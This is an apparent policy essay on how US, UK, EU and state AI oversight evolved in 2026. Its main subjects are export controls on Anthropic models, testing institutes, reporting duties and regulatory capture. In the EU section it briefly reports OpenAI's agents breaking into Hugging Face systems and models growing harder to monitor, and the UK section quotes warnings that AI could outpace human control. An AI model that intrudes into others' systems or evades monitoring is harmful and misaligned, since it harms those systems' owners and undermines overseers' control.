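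The threat of a forced withdrawal gives a company reason to wait for the government if tR > W, where W is what the company loses by waiting, R is what it loses if the government forces it to withdraw a model after release, and t is the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of a forced withdrawal. Anthropic's suspension lasted 18 days, while the order's window is up to 30. If only lost days counted, a company would do better to skip a full 30-day wait even if it were certain to suffer the same suspension. But a sudden withdrawal does more damage per day than a late launch, because it breaks products that customers have already built and nobody knows on the first day when it will end. If a company regarded a withdrawal as equivalent to 300 lost days, an invented figure, it would wait the full 30 days whenever doing so cut the chance of a withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points.

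Anthropic's experience suggests that t may be smaller than officials imply. The company had let the government test its safeguards before launch and had told it the launch date, but Commerce acted anyway. Cooperation gave the company little protection without a rule that bound the government. This also counts against Ball and Frazier's case for voluntary testing, although June was not a fair trial of their plan because Anthropic had no agreed rules to rely on.

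### Did test results lead to the export controls?

No public account of the decision behind the June 12 letter describes a CAISI finding that caused it. If CAISI's findings had caused the letter, this would be the clearest example of the foothold objection, because a body that only gathers information would have supplied it to a body that restricts.

Kessler testified that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that function belonged to another part of Commerce and named CAISI. He did not describe a particular test or its result. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call on Thursday evening and the letter on Friday afternoon, so any government check of the report before then was quick.

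The only publicly known CAISI conclusion comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, Commerce restricted a model whose safeguards its own laboratory thought were very good. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached this view of the old safeguards, so it may not have been available on June 12.

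In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, and whether Commerce had held other companies' models to the same standard. A published CAISI report could have answered most of these questions and settled the argument over whether Fable had revealed anything that weaker models could not do.

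CAISI had a more visible part in ending the restriction. According to the Miami Herald, it tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls came off. Because CAISI could check the safeguards, Commerce could lift the controls without relying on the word of Anthropic or Amazon. The episode also enlarged the testing program, as Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside official evaluators, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the new parts came after a restriction, not before one as the foothold objection would predict.

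| Episode | Legal instrument | Known part of the testing program |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on access to Mythos, spring | None made public | None; it came before the executive order |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export-control letter | No known test result behind it |
| Return of Fable 5, July 1 | End of the export controls | CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | A request | The request followed the pattern in the order |

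### Was testing the foothold?

The best evidence that voluntary testing became licensing comes from the administration's side. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic its June release would be the first test case for the new executive order. The framework did not exist yet, so officials seem to have treated a week-old order that invited companies to take part as a set of expectations, and then punished Anthropic for falling short. With GPT-5.6, the government asked for almost exactly what the order describes, which is early access followed by a release to partners it knew about. A skeptic can fairly say that the order gave officials a template, and that they began to enforce it before they had finished writing it.

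However, the June 12 letter did not rely on the order or on CAISI. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions it cited. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. Commerce could have sent the same letter if CAISI had never existed. It also had a motive, because Mythos had alarmed officials since April and the White House was already limiting access to it.

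Existing law alone does not explain this step, because it is doubtful that the law allowed it. Commerce regularly sends "is-informed" letters, which privately notify a company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers, such as Chinese firms that want advanced chips. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign person in the world, although the regulation it cited is tied to a short list of countries that includes China and Russia.

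More fundamentally, it is doubtful whether letting a foreigner use Fable counts as an "export". Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export if it "releases" the technology to that person. A user who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had taken the view, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export.

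Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that access might amount to release because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because people can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't count sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay also calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made it less likely that a court would ever decide the question.

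To impose controls on Anthropic in June, Commerce needed a plausible statute, the threat of penalties, and a company unwilling to defy it while the courts deliberated. None of these came from the testing program. I think the controls would probably have happened without CAISI or the executive order, though perhaps they would have ended differently.

GPT-5.6 is a harder case. OpenAI's restraint is best explained as a reaction to what had just happened to Anthropic, but the order gave both sides a model for it. Without the order, the government might have asked for something vaguer or worse. By the strict test, the testing program seems to have added little to the chance of the June 12 controls and rather more to the chance that waiting for approval would become routine.

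### Too much discretion, or too little law?

Critics on the left and right mostly blame the lack of a law defining when the government may stop a model and what it owes the company if it does.

Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, that nobody could have planned for it, and that its legal basis is doubtful. He argues that if dangerous cyber abilities were the reason, other laboratories with similar models should have received letters too. An administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set, but officials never published that bar.

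The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse than inconsistency. Because the rules are secret, it says, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that this administration was already in a legal fight with the company over a Department of Defense contract.

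Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on May 26, when the first draft seemed dead. They wrote that without an orderly process, a White House under great pressure would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could devise in a hurry, which was "a recipe for overreach". Seventeen days later, Lutnick sent his letter. This is good though imperfect evidence for Winter and Bullock's warning about unprepared governments. By June the United States had a testing laboratory with nearly two years of practice and a signed order on how to review models, so its officials lacked a settled procedure more than information.

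The export-control statute does contain a procedure, however. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as license applications. He didn't see this as a failing, and told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An administration that can choose among several legal powers will tend to pick the one with the fewest steps, so it might ignore a new AI statute with careful safeguards and use an old one without them. The Center for American Progress anticipates this and wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless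 of the authority used".

The remedy is difficult for a skeptic because a statute would bring rules, reasons and appeals, but would also give a firmer legal basis to a power that now rests on a questionable reading of export law. The Center wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear power to restrict models temporarily. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process. Some on the right want such a power too. In May, more than 60 supporters of Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to require tests and approval before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 87% of Republican voters favored letting the government block models that threaten national security.

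Whether that is a good trade depends on how long the questionable power would last without the statute. If courts would strike the power down, the skeptic should oppose the statute and wait for a lawsuit. But if companies will keep complying before any court can rule, as both did in June, the power already exists, and a statute could at least limit the harm it does.

Congress had several proposals for either choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) mentions a bill that would require testing of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress adds the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which it considers early attempts at a framework. The Remote Access Security Act seems less related to AI policy, but it would let BIS regulate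 remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that this bill suggests its supporters in Congress don't think BIS has that authority now. If it passed, Commerce would have a much firmer legal basis for another letter like the one of June 12, and could send it without CAISI.

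## What became of the other AI reporting duties and evaluation bodies?

CAISI is a single case, and one administration's dispute with one company shaped much of its recent history. Governments have created or proposed several other AI institutions since 2023. If capacity building usually leads to restrictions, some of these should have gained power too. The American reporting duty ended within about a year. Britain's laboratory gained money and influence but no legal powers. The European Union's AI Office can now order a model off the market, but legislators gave it that power in the original statute.

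### The American reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most capable AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing such models or planning to. That September, it proposed regular reporting in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024).

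The process would have had four steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was planning a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations within six months, or planning to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
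4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could finish a reportable training run in under 12 days. BIS thought zero to 15 companies were over one of the thresholds at the time, and that few if any models in use had needed that much computing.

The questions would have covered training plans, the protection of model weights, and safety tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. BIS could have added questions on other matters affecting safety or national security.

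BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among the five companies Winter and Bullock expected the rule to cover, that is 1,000 hours each, about half of one employee's working year. This is far more work than their "one email" implies, but still very little for a company that can afford such a cluster.

The rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run or a release, and some of BIS's reasons for it had nothing to do with restriction. For example, BIS wanted to find out whether the government should stimulate the development of models that defense companies could use. BIS could have changed the thresholds itself. It suggested that its updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered as the industry grew, but it never had the chance to show whether they would.

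President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. The reporting duty had the two weaknesses that Lewis found in short-lived agencies: it came from executive action, and a president of the other party inherited it. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could order another survey without a new statute. Presidents already had that power before 2023, so the duty did not add to the government's legal powers. It may have left BIS with a better idea of whom to ask. No public account connects the survey to the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026.

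### Britain's laboratory

UK AISI began as a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. That November, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made it a permanent institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Companies would share information voluntarily.

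Ministers said the institute was "not a regulator", would not decide government regulation, and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It would also not certify a model as safe, because evaluations might miss something. But ministers wanted it to produce technical tools for regulation, and expected it to test for more dangers over time.

That list originally included biased outputs and discrimination. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the institute in February 2025, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and put more weight on crime and national security.

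The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026. It was also working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The next month, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish proposed international standards. His government's budget put another £500 million into a group of programs that included testing frontier AI, but the money also has to pay for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

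None of the three prime ministers has given UK AISI statutory powers or made it a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model, and if it finds a serious danger, it can only warn the company and the government. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity.

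Demands for such powers grew quickly during 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined the weaknesses of existing law. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain. Later that month Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons committee, Liam Byrne, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

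The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) contains the most definite proposal so far, though a modest one. Ministers said in October that they would look at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the rules surrounding the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and power companies. If Parliament agreed, Britain would have a reporting duty, but it might fall more on the organizations that run essential services than on AI developers.

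### Did the laboratory create the demand for a regulator?

In one respect, British politics seems to fit the foothold objection, because campaigners now cite UK AISI's weakness as a reason to give the state more power. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calls the institute possibly "the world's best fire alarm" and says Britain now needs sprinklers and fire exits too. Nobody could have made that argument in 2022, before the institute existed. Similarly, in American coal mining, the fact that inspectors' reports were ignored became a reason to let inspectors give orders.

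But Ritchie wants to create a separate regulator for the largest models rather than convert UK AISI. He would strictly limit what the institute could tell the regulator, because companies might stop confiding in the institute if their disclosures could be used against them. If ministers took that advice, they would leave the testing staff and their confidential information at the institute and build most of the regulator from scratch. The institute would then have strengthened the case for regulation but done little to make a regulator easier to set up. ControlAI, by contrast, would turn UK AISI itself into the licensing authority.

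The institute has also influenced ministers directly. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks, which he published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud at a committee hearing, a transcript of which appears in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In one part, the institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

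Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts doing these checks might work inside AI companies. The principles go further than asking companies to volunteer their models, but he announced no law to enforce them.

The budget had already provided the extra money before the letter, so the timing doesn't fit very well with a skeptic's reading that a bureau was, as Niskanen would predict, advertising the danger that justifies its budget. An agency trying to frighten its minister would also probably have left out "highly uncertain". Sunak created the institute to warn the government, among other things. Capacity building has done its job if the warning is right, but if it is wrong, an evaluation body with no power to impose restrictions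 has helped to put them on the agenda.

The institute was one of several influences on Burnham, and perhaps not the main one. He told the committee that the companies themselves had been asking for intervention. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months, and that one recent attack had hit the government department that pays benefits and pensions. Labour had already promised "binding regulation" of the largest developers in its 2024 election manifesto, when UK AISI was less than a year old.

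In his October speech, Narayan, a minister, compared the present with 1833, when the British government appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. He called this "a modest beginning", which will not reassure a skeptic. In his account, though, Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, and they achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The example supports capacity building, but it is not a case of a foothold because the restrictions came before the inspectors.

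### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is evidence about a different claim, because it never had to argue for its legal powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office inside its own administration in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff. The AI Act, which entered into force that August, made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models and fixed the date on which it could start enforcing the rules. The office's record can therefore show whether officials with strong powers use them harshly or seek more, but it can't show whether a harmless testing body turns into an enforcer.

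The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, a year before enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could deal with companies only informally during that year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed a code of practice that spelled out how to comply.

Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, and it can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they don't need permission to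 release it, so the system stops short of licensing.

Before the deadline, the Commission said that technical discussions with companies would remain its first choice and that in this respect "nothing changes in August". It nevertheless began using its new powers within a month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their paperwork ready. The office sent developers of the most advanced models additional questions about their duties to manage large-scale risks. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

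The requests came a few weeks after several security incidents at large AI companies, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission had spent a year preparing to send questions and would probably have sent some that month anyway, but the incidents gave it more to ask about.

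When asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information in November. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

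Some campaigners think this is too slow. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' declarations about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on them. Here the restrictive powers already exist, and the campaigners are asking for more capacity to use them.

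The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the office's remit, which originally centered on models, to many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One European office can now deal with these systems instead of up to 27 national authorities. However, systems used in finance, criminal justice or border control still fall under national supervision, according to FoxxeLabs' guide for Irish developers, *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*.

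This is the clearest case so far of an AI institution's mandate growing with help from the body it belongs to, since the AI Office is part of the Commission, which proposed the amendments. But the same package also eased the burden on companies by postponing duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. For example, some organizations that use high-risk systems would have had to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights from August 2026, and now have until December 2027. A skeptic who cares more about restrictions than about the size of the bureaucracy might reasonably accept that exchange.

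### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature came close to creating a specialized AI agency in 2024. The first version of State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications and issue guidance. Anthropic and others objected, and legislators removed the division that August. They kept a smaller board that would have approved rules on audits and on which models the law covered. The bill would still have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down.

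Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish information about each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and must send that office summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

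SB 53 therefore imposes a real reporting duty, but it doesn't include SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases or create a new regulator. It also prevents one kind of gradual expansion, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. A state department reviews them every year but can only recommend changes. Winter and Bullock advise the opposite, letting agencies decide which models count as frontier models.

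New York also softened its AI bill, but its law creates an office to oversee large developers. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, brought most of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the largest fine to $3 million. The new office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and the law applies from January 2027.

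The amendments freed developers from a rule that might have kept a model off the market and, in exchange, gave the state a specialized staff with the power to write regulations. A supporter of the foothold objection would say that this only delays the restriction, since the new office can add requirements later. But the office can't restore the ban on its own, because the legislature removed it from the statute.

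Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute is a free-market think tank, but it calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology. This is further evidence that light duties can win support from people who usually distrust regulation, though a wary reader may take "starting" to mean that more regulation will follow.

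New York's law clearly adds to California's model by giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days, and by having a dedicated office. Illinois's law extends the same basic duties to another large state, but it is less clear that it makes them stricter. None of the three laws requires official approval before a release.

Legislators and governors drove all these changes. No AI agency campaigned for them, because none of the states had one. Wiener had wanted stronger rules from the start, so SB 53 was more a retreat from his first proposal than a first step toward it. The sequence gives some support to Volokh's idea of momentum, since a law passed in one state gave the next state a text to copy, but the version that has spread so far is the mild one.

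### What the record looks like after three years

In this table, "expanded" means that an institution gained tasks, money or powers, so it does not necessarily mean that companies face more restrictions.

| Institution or law | At the start | By December 2026 | Result | Who drove the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty | A mandatory survey in 2024, then a plan for quarterly reports | No duty in force | Ended | A new president |
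| UK AISI | Voluntary testing and research | More money and a role in international standards, but still no statutory powers | Expanded in tasks, stable in powers | Ministers, with warnings from the institute |
| EU AI Office | Supervision of models, with enforcement set for 2026 | Formal requests for information and a wider remit | Expanded | EU legislators, on a proposal from the Commission |
| California | A new agency and a ban on dangerous releases, both proposed | Transparency and reporting duties, using existing state offices | Shrunk | Legislators and the governor |
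| New York | A ban on dangerous releases, passed but never in force | Lighter duties and a new office, both starting in 2027 | Shrunk in restrictions, expanded in capacity | The governor and legislators |
| Illinois | Transparency and reporting duties | The same duties | Stable, but less than a year old | Legislators |

Tasks and budgets have grown more easily than legal powers. That matches the history of the Office of Technology Assessment.

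The government that legislated before it had a specialized office also has the strongest legal powers. Britain and the United States began with testing laboratories, and neither has passed a licensing law. This counts against a simple version of the foothold objection, in which laboratories come first and restrictions follow. But governments that dislike regulation may choose a laboratory as a substitute for it. Sunak announced UK AISI while arguing that Britain should not rush to regulate AI. If such governments were unlikely to pass strict laws anyway, we can learn little about the effect of their laboratories from the lack of strict laws.

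Three years is also short compared with the historical cases. The FTC replaced the Bureau of Corporations after 11 years, and the Bureau of Mines gained the right to inspect coal mines only after 31 years.

UK AISI and CAISI have each existed for about three years without receiving statutory power to license models, but this is weak evidence that they never will. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that such a body has a 5% chance of receiving that power in any given year. The chance of seeing no case in their six combined years would be 0.95^6, or about 74%, yet each body would have a 64% chance of becoming a licensing authority over 20 years. At the usual 95% confidence level, six years without a case rules out only annual chances above about 39%. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the two bodies as independent when the same models and cyberattacks have alarmed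 both governments.

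## Do reporting and testing rules protect the largest AI companies?

Skeptics might regret creating a testing body, even one that never gained any power, if it hindered competitors of the largest AI companies. Paperwork that a large company handles easily can be a serious expense for a start-up. Companies with many lobbyists and technical experts also tend to have more influence over the rules, and a company that meets its evaluators every month learns what they want long before a newcomer does.

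### Stigler's theory and the reply to it

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. A government can help an industry in ways the industry can't help itself, such as by keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes or fixing prices. The few companies that benefit gain a great deal, so they organize to win these favors, while each customer loses too little to organize against them. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let a new major carrier start up since 1938.

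*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article critical of hasty technology laws, argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture doesn't require corruption. Officials who learn about frontier models mainly from the people who build them may come to see the subject the same way. The paper also predicts that AI will threaten the incomes of lawyers, universities, media companies and health care providers, who might all want a central AI regulator to protect them. But these groups would gain little from a laboratory that tests whether models can help make a biological weapon.

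Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reply that scholars often assert capture without proving it. A rule can be good for both an industry and the public. They argue that to demonstrate capture, one has to specify what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry intended and worked for this shift.

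Carpenter and Moss also think capture comes in degrees, and that a partly captured agency may still be better than none. The effects of capture can be limited, for example by the publicly funded consumer advocates who take part in some American insurance regulation. They distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets its own rules weakened. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has much less reason to object to corrosive capture.

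### A $2 million duty

If reporting and testing cost every AI developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 4% for one with $50 million. If both companies would otherwise keep 10% of their revenue as profit, the expense would reduce the large company's profit by 0.1% and the small one's by 40%.

The large company might even profit from such a rule. At the same 10% margin, an extra $20 million in sales, only 0.1% of its revenue, would cover its compliance costs. It could easily gain that much if the rule drove one modest rival out of business.

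A size threshold changes the result. California's SB 53 has two, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties fall only on the large ones. If the whole $2 million applied only above the revenue line, the burden would look like this:

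| Annual revenue | Cost with no size threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 0 |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The heaviest burden drops from 4% of revenue to 0.4%, and the company that bears it is ten times as big. The real law doesn't completely exempt smaller frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must still publish a report giving a model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. Developers would give their customers most of this information anyway. The law doesn't apply to start-ups that build products on someone else's model.

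Thresholds give companies near the line a reason to stay below it. With a 10% margin, a company that has just crossed $500 million needs another $20 million in sales to recover the $2 million cost of compliance, so it would be better off stopping at $500 million than landing between $500 million and $520 million. This hardly matters for a company whose revenue doubles every year, because it would grow through that range in about three weeks. But if compliance cost $50 million, the range would extend to $1 billion. Companies might then turn down business, or keep a training run just under 10^26 operations. So a threshold that does no harm today could become an obstacle to growth if legislators later attached heavier duties to it.

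The affiliate rule prevents a large company from escaping the law by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines affiliates by control, so a start-up can take a large company's money without becoming an affiliate as long as that company doesn't control it.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would count as small. To address this, Anthropic proposed a legislative framework in June 2026 that would cover any developer of models trained with more than 10^25 operations that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but a company below both the revenue and spending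 thresholds would be exempt.

No revenue threshold makes up for lost time, though. A start-up with one finished model and enough cash for a year loses about 8% of that year if it has to wait 30 days for a government review. OpenAI can keep selling its older models while it waits.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on whether rules like these hurt small companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the arrival of new ones by half. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, puts the fall in new apps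 at 47%. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so some of the missing apps would have found users. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, left out an important variable, and probably overestimated the exits. This objection is serious because, without apps unaffected by the law for comparison, any other change in the Play Store around May 2018, such as Google removing old apps, would look like an effect of the law.

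Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied concentration more directly in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded which outside companies supplied advertising, analytics and similar technology to more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

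A reporting duty for frontier developers would be unlikely to have an effect this large. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, however small, and requires it to let people see, correct, erase and move that data. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered at most 15 companies, and a duty that small companies don't owe can't push a third of them out of the market.

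The vendor study is more worrying for supporters of AI testing, because it suggests that customers can concentrate a market without a regulator telling them to. Websites may have dropped small vendors because a famous name felt safer under a new and uncertain law. Businesses might similarly come to prefer AI models that a government laboratory has examined. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make that preference a rule for one very large customer, the federal government. It proposes that federal agencies ban frontier AI systems from government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A new competitor would then have to wait for testing before it could sell to the government, even though the testers had no power to stop its release.

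### What the largest developers have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. Many people suspected regulatory capture, because licensing is a familiar way to keep newcomers out and Altman ran the company with the most famous AI product. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, feared instead that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without facing any real liability.

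West's worry was the more common one among the 17 AI policy experts whom Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned ordinary advocacy. These interviews record what informed people believed in the early years of AI policy, but they don't provide the proof that Carpenter and Moss demand. Wei and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, more technical expertise inside government. They see capacity building as partly a defense against capture, because officials who can test a model themselves depend less on its developer's account of it.

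By 2025, Google and OpenAI were instead asking for federal preemption of state AI laws in their comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, while other groups wanted help for smaller companies, according to Just Security. One national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, both for start-ups and for Google, so this request fits Stigler's theory only if the national rule turns out to be weak or to favor the companies that asked for it.

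The best-known accusation of capture came that October, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

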